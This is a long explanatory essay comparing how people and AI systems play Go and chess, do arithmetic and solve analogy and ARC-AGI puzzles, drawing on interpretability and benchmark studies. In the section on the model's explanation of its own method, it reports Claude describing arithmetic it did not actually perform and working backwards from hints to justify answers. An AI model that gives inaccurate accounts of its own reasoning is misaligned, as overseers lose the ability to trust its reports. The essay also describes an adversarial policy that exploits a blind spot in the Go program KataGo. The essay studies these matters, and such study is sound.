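Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. A typical position offers about 250 legal moves. Counting stones is a poor way to judge who is ahead, so nobody could write a good scoring rule by hand, and Deep Blue's method was not much use for Go.

After Deep Blue's win, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat people at Go. By 2014, forecasts were much shorter. Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs, told *Wired* that a win without a handicap was maybe ten years away, but added that he did not like to make predictions. Nick Bostrom noted in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that programs were improving by about one amateur grade a year and might beat the world champion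 in about a decade if that continued. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, four games to one.

Bostrom's estimate applied only if Go programs kept improving at the same rate. That rate came from programs that evaluated a position largely by playing it out to the end many times with semi-random moves. Progress departed from the trend after AlphaGo's developers added neural networks trained to evaluate positions. Simon and Newell's date also depended on a particular method, since they expected human-like heuristics to achieve top-level play quickly.

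AlphaGo used one network to suggest moves, which DeepMind first trained to predict the moves of strong human players, and another to estimate the chance of winning from a position. Its search ran in rounds:

1. Starting from the current position, it followed the most promising move at each step until it reached a position it had not yet examined.
2. It estimated the chance of winning from there. AlphaGo combined the second network's estimate with a quick play-out, and later versions used the network alone.
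3. It used the result to update the average for every move along the path.
4. After many thousands of rounds, it played the move it had explored most often.

In the first step, the most promising move is the one with the highest value of Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n). Q is the move's average result so far, P is the probability the first network gave it, N is the number of rounds that have passed through the position, n is the number of those rounds that tried the move, and c is a constant that sets how strongly the search favors exploring less-tried moves.

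If c is 1 and 100 rounds have passed, a natural-looking move with a probability of 0.5 and an average of 0.52 over 60 tries has a value of about 0.60. An odd-looking move with a probability of only 0.02 but an average of 0.60 over two tries has a value of about 0.67, so the search tries it next. If the results stay good, the search gives it more and more rounds, and the program may end up playing a move that its first network predicted a person would hardly ever choose.

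In the second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo's 37th move astonished the commentators. AlphaGo's network estimated the chance of a human playing it at about one in ten thousand. Lee won the fourth game with a 78th move that the network rated about equally unlikely. Many people treat move 37 as the standard example of machine thinking that people don't share, but a move this improbable can come from an unfamiliar method or just from very good play.

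DeepMind's next program, AlphaZero, learned chess and Go by playing against itself, without any human games. In chess it examined about 60,000 positions a second, well over a thousand times fewer than Deep Blue but 30,000 times more than a person. Its network partly serves the same function as a master's memory for patterns. In 1997 Simon and Munakata had predicted that pattern recognition would gradually replace brute-force search, and that machines would have to learn the patterns for themselves. Rushton and Marsland had also been right that learning would matter. The early researchers' ideas about method therefore fit AlphaZero much better than they fit Deep Blue.

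### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

If AlphaZero represents chess differently from people, researchers might be able to find the difference inside its network. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ideas that the program uses and human players don't, and then tried to teach them to people. Their method had four stages:

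1. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred in a position with lines it had considered and rejected. They then searched for a direction in the network's internal numbers along which the preferred line scored higher at every step. Each such direction was a candidate concept.
2. They kept a concept only if examples of it helped another AI system, which did not have the concept, to improve at similar positions.
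3. They discarded concepts that human games could account for about as well as AlphaZero's own games.
4. They turned the remaining concepts into chess puzzles for four top grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

In one puzzle, White's queen and rooks are aimed at a weakened black king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing a pawn or piece with the rook. AlphaZero instead pulls its queen back to begin regrouping on the other side of the board. This plan gives Black time to respond, but it is the only one that keeps White's advantage.

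The grandmasters first solved puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to others, then tried a new set. An earlier version of the paper, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues' *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), gives each player's rate of agreement with AlphaZero's move:

| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0% | 42% |
| Second | 33% | 58% |
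| Third | 25% | 42% |
| Fourth | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, but each saw only 36 to 48 puzzles over the three rounds. The fourth player's gain was one puzzle in a round of 16. Some of the improvement could also have come from learning to expect surprising moves.

Even so, the result makes AlphaZero look less alien, because people could learn at least some of its ideas from a few examples, without a new vocabulary. Schut and colleagues suggest that human players start with fixed expectations about which ideas matter in which positions, while AlphaZero combines much the same ideas more freely. That would be a fairly modest structural difference. The result also fits *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, which reports that many human chess concepts can be read out of the network, even though it never saw a human game and was not rewarded for human-like play. The game itself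 seems to lead different learners to some of the same ideas.

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, by Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, suggests the opposite about another program, a network that plays at grandmaster level without any search. The researchers tested whether they could tell from the network's internal numbers that a position contained a human concept, such as control of the centre. Their accuracy was as high as 85% in the early layers, but by the fifteenth of the 18 layers it had typically fallen to between 50% and 65%. Guessing would give 50%. They conclude that the network's thinking becomes more alien in deeper layers.

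A more ordinary explanation is that the last layers have to produce a move, and the network doesn't need to keep passing along the fact that White controls the centre once it has used it. A stronger sign of difference from humans is that the same network falls to nearly amateur level in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back row at the start. Human masters also rely on familiar patterns, as the memory experiment found, but grandmasters still play Chess960 very well.

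### The blind spot in superhuman Go programs

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a free Go program much stronger than any person. The program played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned what worked. After training, it won more than 97% of its games against it, although it was poor at ordinary Go.

In the best attack, the attacker lets KataGo surround a small group of the attacker's stones, so that KataGo's own stones form a ring. The attacker then gradually surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo plays elsewhere as if the ring were safe until it is too late, and loses the whole ring. More search doesn't reliably prevent this, since the attack can succeed even when KataGo runs ten million rounds of search for each move. One of the researchers, a strong amateur player, learned the attack and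 beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

People find these positions easy because they can trace the ring by eye and count its remaining open points. KataGo may fail because its network judges a group's safety by passing information from each stone to its neighbours, which could go wrong when the group closes into a loop. Whatever the cause, the error reveals something about how the program works, as GPT-4's trouble with 29 letters does. KataGo judges whether stones are safe better than any professional in ordinary games, but it evidently does so in a different way.

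The comparison is a little unfair to KataGo, because nobody can look for a human champion's weaknesses by playing millions of games against them while their play stays the same. People may have blind spots that no one has been able to find. But it would be surprising if a champion had one that an average club player could see.

KataGo's developer tried to repair the fault by adding positions from the attacks to its training. According to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), the researchers then retrained their attacker, and it won 65% of its games against the repaired version of December 2023, running 4,096 rounds of search per move. The developer added positions from that attack as well, but another version of the attacker, which builds a bigger and more oblong ring, won 56% of its games against the May 2024 network, even when KataGo ran 65,536 rounds per move. By mid-2024 the repairs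 had made the attack harder without removing the weakness. KataGo seemed to have learned about particular rings rather than the general rule that a ring can be captured.

### How far board games can stand for general reasoning

Rushton and Marsland noted that researchers in the 1970s hoped the techniques behind a master-level chess program would carry over to language and to proving theorems. Deep Blue's techniques mostly did not carry over. The historian Thomas Haigh says in Live Science's *What Is Intelligence?* that AI researchers had expected this since the 1970s, and had decided that playing chess well wasn't a test of intelligence. They had a reason to drop the test, though doing so can look like moving the goalposts. Chess had seemed a good test because people need general abilities to play it well, but the programs were getting better without them.

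In 1957, Simon and Newell distinguished well-structured problems, which have a clear goal and a known way of calculating the answer, from most of the problems executives face, such as drafting a policy on sick leave. Deep Blue could look ahead because the rules of chess fix what each move does, but nobody can list every way that staff might respond to a new policy. AlphaZero could learn from tens of millions of games against itself because every game ended in a result that no one could dispute. It may take years to learn whether a sick-leave policy was any good, and even then people may disagree about it.

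In mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answer, it is therefore reasonable to expect machines to overtake people as they did in chess and Go, by methods that people don't use and on dates that experts misjudge. It is much less safe to expect this in management or personal advice. A win in one field is also weak evidence of when a general machine will arrive. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol at Go nineteen years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess, but it could only play Go.

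## How a language model adds two numbers, compared with how people do it

The attack on KataGo shows that the program judges safety in an odd way, but it doesn't reveal the exact method. Human and machine methods are easier to compare for addition, because most people learn a standard procedure at school and researchers have traced much of the calculation inside several language models.

### Two paths to 95

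Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku works out 36 + 59 without writing any steps. Claude 3.5 Haiku is a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. A person using the school method adds 6 and 9 to get 15, writes 5, carries 1, then adds 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. The model does this instead:

1. One path estimates the size of the answer. It treats the sum as something near 36 plus something near 60 and arrives at something near 92.
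2. At the same time, another path handles the last digits. One number ends in 6 and the other in 9, so the sum ends in 5.
3. Later layers combine the two results into 95.

The estimate doesn't have to be very accurate. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so an estimate that is off by as much as 4 is still closer to 95 than to 85 or 105. The estimate also replaces the carried 1, which in the school method determines whether the answer is in the eighties or the nineties.

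The model's steps differ from those of the school method, which is a structural difference, but people also use memorised sums and estimates. The last-digit path depends on a memorised table of one-digit sums, as the school method does. In 1999 Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues reported that bilingual volunteers who had practised exact sums in one language were slower at them in the other, while practice at estimating sums carried over. They concluded that exact and approximate arithmetic rely on different systems in the brain. Many people would also do this sum without the school method, by adding 60 to 36 and taking away 1.

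### How researchers trace a path and test it

Lindsey and colleagues considered the model's individual neurons hard to interpret because many seem to have several unrelated functions. They trained a second network to imitate the model using 30 million units called features, of which only a few are active at any moment. A feature often responds to one recognisable thing. To find out what the arithmetic features respond to, they ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which sums activated each feature. They then calculated how strongly each active feature affected the others and the answer, and kept the strongest links.

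The resulting diagram describes the imitation, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, Anthropic's team changed the activity inside Claude itself. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Claude answered 98. Only the last digit changed, as one would expect if a separate path produces it, and the 8 makes sense as the last digit of 9 + 9. But when they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, Claude answered 91, where the same logic (6 + 6) predicts 92, so the diagram doesn't capture everything.

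A second test used a sentence with no plus sign. Given a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, Claude filled in the year 1995, apparently by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began. The feature for "6 plus 9" was active here too. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for "9 plus 9", Claude's answer changed to 1998. This would be hard to explain if the model had simply memorised the answer to 36 + 59.

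These experiments give good evidence that both paths exist and affect the answer, but they can't rule out others that the tools missed. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes, so their examples aren't a representative sample of how the model thinks.

The same tools also revealed steps that a person would recognise. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude first activates features for Texas and then features for Austin. Replacing the Texas features with California ones makes it answer Sacramento. Claude also uses a more direct association between Dallas and Austin, but it relies mainly on the two steps, which most people would describe if asked how they reached the answer.

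### The model's explanation of its own method

When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. They also traced the answer in that conversation and found the same active features as before, so the model hadn't switched to the school method.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests why Claude's explanation of how it adds differs from how it actually adds. Claude learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people had written, but it had to learn to do arithmetic in its head without that guidance. Its explanation therefore describes how people say they add. On harder problems, Claude sometimes described a calculation, such as finding the cosine of a large number, but the researchers found no evidence that it had done the calculation. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes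 worked backwards to find steps that would lead there.

People do this too. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Forty percent chose the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, almost everyone denied it. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain their choices with general theories about why someone would choose a thing, and Anthropic thinks Claude does something similar.

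In a 1998 study, Robert Siegler and Elsbeth Stern gave second-graders problems like 18 + 5 − 5. Most of the children at some point began answering too quickly to have added and subtracted, but still said they had. A machine's false explanation of its own reasoning is therefore poor evidence that it thinks differently from people.

A model that describes the school method may actually be using it. Claude had to answer 36 + 59 in one word, but a reasoning model that adds two long numbers column by column in its chain of thought can use each written digit and carry to produce the next. In that case the model is following the school method in its text, though the network may still compute each column's total by other means.

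### Numbers as points on circles

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how three open models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, represent numbers. They found that each model represents a number partly by its place on a line and partly by its positions on four circles, which have 2, 5, 10 and 100 places. On the circle with 10 places, numbers with the same last digit, such as 6, 16 and 36, share a position.

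Adding then means turning. Each step on the circle of ten is 36 degrees, so a number ending in 6 sits at 216 degrees and a number ending in 9 at 324 degrees. Together they make 540 degrees, which is one full turn and 180 degrees more, and 180 degrees is the position of 5. Here is the whole sum:

| Circle | One step | 36 | 59 | Total, less full turns | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 places | 180° | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd |
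| 5 places | 72° | 72° | 288° | 0° | Multiple of 5 |
| 10 places | 36° | 216° | 324° | 180° | Ends in 5 |
| 100 places | 3.6° | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |

The other circles probably help the model tell apart numbers that are close together on the last circle, even though the last circle seems sufficient by itself. The numbers 94 and 95 are only 3.6 degrees apart on it, so a small error would confuse them, but they are on opposite sides of the circle of two. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, gives this as a likely reason for the extra circles but treats the question as open.

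A researcher could find a circle in a model's vectors even if the model didn't use it. To check whether GPT-J uses the circles, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced its vector for that number with one built from the line and the four circles for the right number. At best, this pushed GPT-J towards the right answer about 86% as strongly as pasting in its own vector for the right number. The figure was 37% for a vector built from powers of the number (the number itself, its square, its cube and so on).

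The researchers suspect that models do the turning with something like the school identity cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, but they couldn't isolate the calculation. A model could use this identity if a point's coordinates are the cosine and sine of its angle. For 6 and 9 on the circle of ten, it gives (−0.81 × 0.81) − (−0.59 × −0.59), or about −1, which is the cosine of 180 degrees.

The method is less alien than the trigonometry makes it sound. As Kantamneni and Tegmark point out, decimal digits also go round in circles, like the units wheel of an old car's odometer, which returns to 0 after 9. The two methods differ in how the circles are connected. An odometer's tens wheel moves on when the units wheel passes 9, which is a mechanical carry. In the scheme that Goodfire describes, the model works out each circle's total separately and in parallel, and the final positions identify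 the answer only when combined.

This also fits the study of Claude. The circle of ten corresponds to the last-digit path, and the line and the circle of 100 could supply the rough size. Two teams using different tools on different models reached compatible descriptions, which makes it less likely that either description is a product of the tools used.

Goodfire found that Llama 3.1 8B uses the same mechanism for dates. When asked which month comes six months after August, the model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February, all before it produces a word. Many people would count through the months instead. When the researchers altered the circles, the model's answer changed accordingly, although they had to amplify the circles to many times their natural strength.

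### Brain recordings and the parts that solve a puzzle

Researchers can trace how a model works by switching its features on and off, but they can't do the same in a person's brain, so they have looked for resemblances between a model's internal activity and brain recordings. In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) asked whether the parts of a model that resemble the brain are the parts that produce its answers.

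Pinier and colleagues gave 17 language models, with between 3 billion and 72 billion weights, puzzles that show seven words and ask for the eighth. After "hat hat hat risk hat hat hat", the answer is "risk". In an earlier experiment, 25 adults had solved such puzzles with icons instead of words while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity and a camera tracked their eyes. Pinier and colleagues compared these recordings with the models' attention heads. A large model has thousands of these components, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one.

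Voltages and a network's internal numbers have no common scale, so the researchers compared them indirectly. The puzzles follow eight patterns, which make 28 pairs. For each pair, the researchers measured how much the brain's responses to the two patterns differed and how much a head's outputs differed. A head counts as brain-like if the same pairs differ a lot in both. Separately, they estimated how much each head helps the model get the answer. They copied the head's output from a normal run into a run with a scrambled pattern and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

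The two rankings were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.017, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. The researchers then removed heads from the top of each ranking down and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing the same number of heads at random. A third ranking ordered heads by how well they represent the abstract pattern regardless of language or format.

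| Heads removed first | Largest extra loss of accuracy | Share of all heads removed by then |
|---|---|---|
| Those with most effect on the answer | 42.6 points | 12.5% |
| Those that best represent the pattern | 20.7 points | 19.5% |
| Those most like the brain recordings | 12.8 points | 24.5% |

The brain-like heads contribute something, since removing them hurt performance more than removing random heads did in 15 of the 17 models. The match was especially misleading for one group of heads, which attend to the item that appears only once. People also tend to look there, but removing these heads did less damage than removing heads at random.

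This is a good reason not to infer a shared method from a resemblance to the brain. It is much weaker evidence that people and models solve the puzzle differently, because the recordings may not capture the solving. Pinier and colleagues compared how the signal from the front of the scalp rose and fell during the 600 milliseconds after the eyes came to rest on an item. They acknowledge that this signal may reflect looking, attention or difficulty as well as reasoning. If it mostly reflects looking, we would expect the heads that match it to be the ones that take in the items. *Large Language Models Show Signs of Alignment with Human Neurocognition* (2025), which first reported the recordings, had already cautioned that such comparisons show where in a model the pattern occurs but reveal little about the mechanism behind it.

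Resemblance to the brain may matter more than the puzzle suggests. For *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026), Gabriele Merlin and Mariya Toneva trained models to predict brain activity badly while keeping them good at predicting text. These models did worse on language tests, particularly of grammar and meaning, than models that matched brain activity well. Both results can be right, because understanding a sentence and completing a pattern may use different parts of a model, and retraining a whole network differs from removing some of its heads.

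### Thinking time in people and models

The best-known evidence that people and models are similar comes from *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, published in *PNAS* in November 2025. Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues gave people and reasoning models the same seven kinds of problem, from sums to puzzles with coloured grids. They compared how long people took with how many tokens the models wrote before answering. They counted tokens instead of timing the models because a model's speed depends mainly on its hardware.

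Problems that took people longer also took the models more tokens. For the model DeepSeek-R1, *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.57 within one kind of problem, which means that people's times account for about a third of the variation in the model's token counts. Between kinds of problem, the correlation was 0.97, but this is less impressive than it looks because it is based on only seven averages.

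Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, varied the amount of written reasoning in another model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. This made little difference to accuracy in five of six tasks, even though one setting removed the written reasoning altogether. If the model could answer nearly as well without writing out its steps, the number of steps can hardly measure the work it needed to do. Vankov and colleagues suggest that developers train models on examples in which harder problems have longer solutions, and that the models reproduce this pattern.

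A result that Hu and Wang cite weighs somewhat against that explanation. When researchers train a model simply to copy the written reasoning of a reward-trained model, the average correlation between its token counts and human times falls from 0.64 to 0.34. If the match came from copying lengths in examples, this training should preserve it.

People take longer over sums that involve carrying when the numbers are written in digits, but not reliably when they are written in words. Hu and Wang found the same pattern in the token counts of the larger of the two models they tested. This is compatible with the finding that Claude adds 36 and 59 without a carrying step, because the models in the timing studies were writing out their work. Writing out the school method takes an extra phrase when there is a 1 to carry, however the writer gets 15 from 6 and 9.

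The timing results are real, but they reveal little about Marr's middle level. De Varda and colleagues accept this. In their replies to critics, they argue that people and models are alike in how much work a good solution takes, and don't claim that both follow the same steps. De Varda also told MIT News for *The cost of thinking* that the written steps often contain errors or nonsense even when the answer is right, so the actual computation probably happens elsewhere in the network.

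Even the similarity in effort has limits. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, argues that people and reasoning models both detect when a problem is hard, but people then tend to give up while models keep going. This difference shows up only when comparing responses to the same problem, not when comparing easy problems with hard ones.

### Whether the newest models work this way

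Most of this evidence comes from models that are small or old by the standards of late 2026. GPT-J dates from 2021 and got only 80.5% of the two-digit sums right. The brain study included larger models and found the same ordering in all 17, but it tested only models whose weights anyone can download, and they had to answer immediately, without a chain of thought.

The circles will probably turn up in many newer models, since several teams have found them in networks from different developers, though the way models use them may change. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the circles for the finished sum had less influence in Llama 3.1 8B, the most accurate of their three models, than in the other two. They also note that Google's Gemma 2 reads each digit as a separate token. Unlike a model that reads 36 as one token, it therefore needs some way to combine 3 and 6 into 36.

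Instead of adding internally, a current model may write out the columns or run a short program that uses a computer's ordinary binary arithmetic. In 2025, the tracing methods still needed much improvement to handle problems harder than sums. Anthropic reported that it took a few hours of human effort to understand what its tools showed for a prompt of tens of words, while reasoning models were already writing thousands of words before they answered.

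## Analogy and pattern puzzles given to people and machines

For most kinds of thinking, unlike addition, there is no standard human method to compare with a model's. But researchers can change a puzzle in ways that shouldn't matter to anyone who has understood it, and see whether people's or models' answers go wrong. Many have used puzzles that require finding a rule from one or a few examples, which sceptics often said language models could not do.

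One kind of puzzle is the letter-string analogy. If abbcd becomes abcd, what does ijkkl become? Most people say ijkl, because the first string lost its repeated letter. But a solver who deleted the third letter each time would also get abcd and ijkl. Finding out which rule a solver used requires another string, such as mmnop, where removing the repeated letter gives mnop and deleting the third letter gives mmop.

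### Letter strings in unfamiliar alphabets

In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, beat the average student at most kinds of letter-string problem. Such puzzles had been in print for decades, so the model might have been copying patterns from its training text. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, checked this by rewriting the problems with made-up alphabets, which they showed to the solver each time. They moved between 2 and 20 letters in some alphabets and used symbols instead of letters in others. If e and m have swapped places, for example, replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet turns abcd into abcm and ijkl into ijke.

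They gave 263 people 14 problems each and tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same types. On the simplest problems, averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75% right, GPT-3 49% and GPT-4 45%. People did about as well with the strange alphabets as with the normal one, but the models' scores fell sharply. The gap was smaller on harder problems, mostly because people did badly too. When a problem needed one more step, such as applying a rule about letters to a row of numbers, people got 36% right and GPT-3 33%.

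Lewis and Mitchell found a similar weakness with grids of digits in which one entry is missing. When the gap was in the bottom right corner, GPT-4 got 81% right and people got 72%. When the gap was in a random position, people got 77% and GPT-4 only 48%, although in a separate check GPT-4 could always identify where the gap was. A model trained to continue text may do better when the last entry is missing because the answer is what comes next, whereas a person can look at the grid in any order.

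Webb and colleagues replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) that GPT-4 struggled with altered alphabets because it had difficulty counting. When they let it run code to count positions, it did about as well as people. Counting can't be the whole explanation on the easiest problems, because Lewis and Mitchell had checked that the models could usually name the next letter in a made-up alphabet. Still, a system that solves the problem once it can count seems to have some grasp of the analogy.

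These results are all from models from 2023 or earlier. Lewis and Mitchell also deliberately excluded reasoning models and prompts that asked for written steps. A current reasoning model would probably do much better because it can write out the altered alphabet and number the letters, but that wouldn't show that it does the task the way people do.

### Chollet's grid puzzles

In 2019 François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, published 800 puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. In one puzzle, the first grids contain green lines on a black background, and some of the lines close into loops. The second grids are identical except that the black cells inside the loops have turned yellow. The solver gets a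 new grid of green lines and must get every cell of the matching second grid right.

The puzzles accompany Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills. He considers skill alone a poor measure because developers can achieve it with enough data. Very roughly, his formula divides the difficulty of the new problems a system learns to handle by the knowledge it started with plus the experience it needed. By this definition, a person who plays Go decently after fifty games may be more intelligent than a program that plays better after fifty million.

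Chollet thought that language models mostly retrieved and blended patterns from their training text, and so would fail at even simple tasks that were really new. For five years, the scores were consistent with this view. GPT-3 got 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o, despite much greater investment, got 5% in 2024. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, recounts that a program with no language model had done better, winning the first contest in 2020 with about 20%. The program tried combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted the examples.

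In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% at about $20 a puzzle, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. ARC Prize later estimated that the second run cost about $4,500 a puzzle, while a person would do one for about $5. Within a year, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 90.5% for under $12 a puzzle. Chollet accepted that o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way that earlier language models could not, but he didn't think it was AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles. OpenAI had also trained o3 on most of the public training puzzles.

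In a study by LeGris and colleagues, which *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) cites as a robust human baseline, people averaged about 64% on the harder half of the public ARC puzzles. ARC Prize often gives the human score as 100%, meaning that each puzzle was solved by some people, though few individuals would solve them all.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with puzzles that need several rules at once. They take people about five minutes each, compared with thirty seconds for the first version, and the average participant in ARC Prize's tests got about 60%. The released version of o3 got about 3%. The best entry in that year's competition, which limits computing power, reached 24% at $0.20 a puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and 97.5% on the first version, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus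 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Four competition teams scored above 85% in results announced on 4 December 2026, led by Yi-Chia Chen's Fields Model with 91.25%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). Chen's system ran on open-source AI without internet access, according to the winners' press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*.

Some of the progress probably comes from training on similar puzzles. Developers can have a model invent new puzzles, check its solutions automatically and train it on the successful reasoning, potentially millions of times. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened, on purpose or not. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, it sent the grids as numbers without saying which colours they stood for, but the model still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning, which are the colours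 ARC uses. If a model has practised on enough similar puzzles, the test puzzles may not be new to it in the sense that Chollet's definition requires, even if the organisers keep them secret.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games on a 64-by-64 grid. Players have to work out for themselves what the controls do and how to win. For each level a machine completes, ARC Prize divides the number of moves a fairly good first-time human player needed by the number the machine needed, and squares the result. A machine that takes 20 moves where the person took 10 gets 25%. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the first level is worth a fifteenth of the score and the last is worth a third.

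At release, the best model scored 0.5%. A model that completed only the first level of every game, at a human pace, would have scored 6.7%, so the leading models were mostly failing, or wasting moves, on a level meant to introduce the game. Their scores then rose very quickly:

| Model | Date of report, 2026 | ARC Prize's common setup | Setup that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 0.5% | |
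| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | |

The two columns differ in what the model can remember. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the official test discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move. OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise older material when it ran out of room. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's settings.

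Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the higher score to the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. That seems too harsh, because the people who set the human baseline remembered why they had made their last move, and the adapter used for Astra keeps the model's own reasoning. Chollet sensibly accepts general settings that any customer can use but rejects software made specially for the benchmark. Researchers at Duke University had shown why with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Their custom harness raised its score on one game from 0% to 97.1% but left it at 0% on another.

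GPT-6 Astra also used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state of play. A person playing for ten minutes probably wouldn't do that, though a programmer taking notes might. Opus 5 had already turned some games into algebra, including equations for reflections. These differences in the written steps seem to help.

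Astra still costs far more than a person. Its best run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 for a game that most people finish in minutes. More reasoning per move lowered the total cost because the model needed fewer moves. In the common setup, Astra scored 38.6% for $48,000 at medium effort and 62.7% for $26,000 at maximum effort.

The benchmark measures only part of what Chollet means by intelligence. It counts moves in the game, which are one kind of experience, but not the calculation between moves or the model's training. Leaving out training matters because models released after March could have practised on similar games. Opus 5 scored far better than its predecessor on ARC-AGI-3, but The Decoder reports a much smaller gain on Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move,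 but did worse than the older Opus 4.8 on a game that combined its rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this is consistent with training on that type of game, although the Witness results can't establish what Anthropic trained Opus 5 on.

People bring experience to such games too. Most of ARC Prize's testers had presumably played video games, and the designers rely on everyone knowing that objects fall, bounce and block each other. A machine has practised more, so its score is weaker evidence of how well it learns. But the score still reflects more than memorisation, because the machine had to work out games it had not seen.

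### How Chollet's timeline changed

In August 2025, Chollet said he had shortened his estimate for AGI from about ten years to about five, which points to around 2030. He said he changed it because the new reasoning systems could adapt to unfamiliar problems instead of just reproducing patterns, and this progress on a main obstacle had begun sooner than he expected.

He did not think the rest was just a matter of scale. ARC Prize (2025) still said that AGI would need new ideas. In April 2026, the *ARC-AGI-3* paper said that models could automate a field only if they already knew a lot about it and could check their answers exactly. By contrast, it described human reasoning as not bound by knowledge of a field.

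People can reason about things they know little about, but they often reason much better about things they know. In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox gave students a logic problem in which they had to choose which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. When the rule was about letters and numbers, none of the 40 students got it right. When it was about the legal drinking age, about three quarters did, though the logic was the same.

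The first version of ARC-AGI remained hard for AI for about five years, the second for at most sixteen months, and the third for less than six months, counting scores with retained reasoning. ARC Prize is working on a fourth version, planned for early 2027, to test whether machines can invent new ideas. Scores should be low at launch because the foundation looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for current AI. Low scores will show that a gap remains, but they will be weak evidence of how long it will last. Chollet has suggested that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer create tests that are easy for them and hard for AI. This is a reasonable standard for ordinary mental work, although it depends on how hard people look for new weaknesses.

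### Right answers from unintended rules

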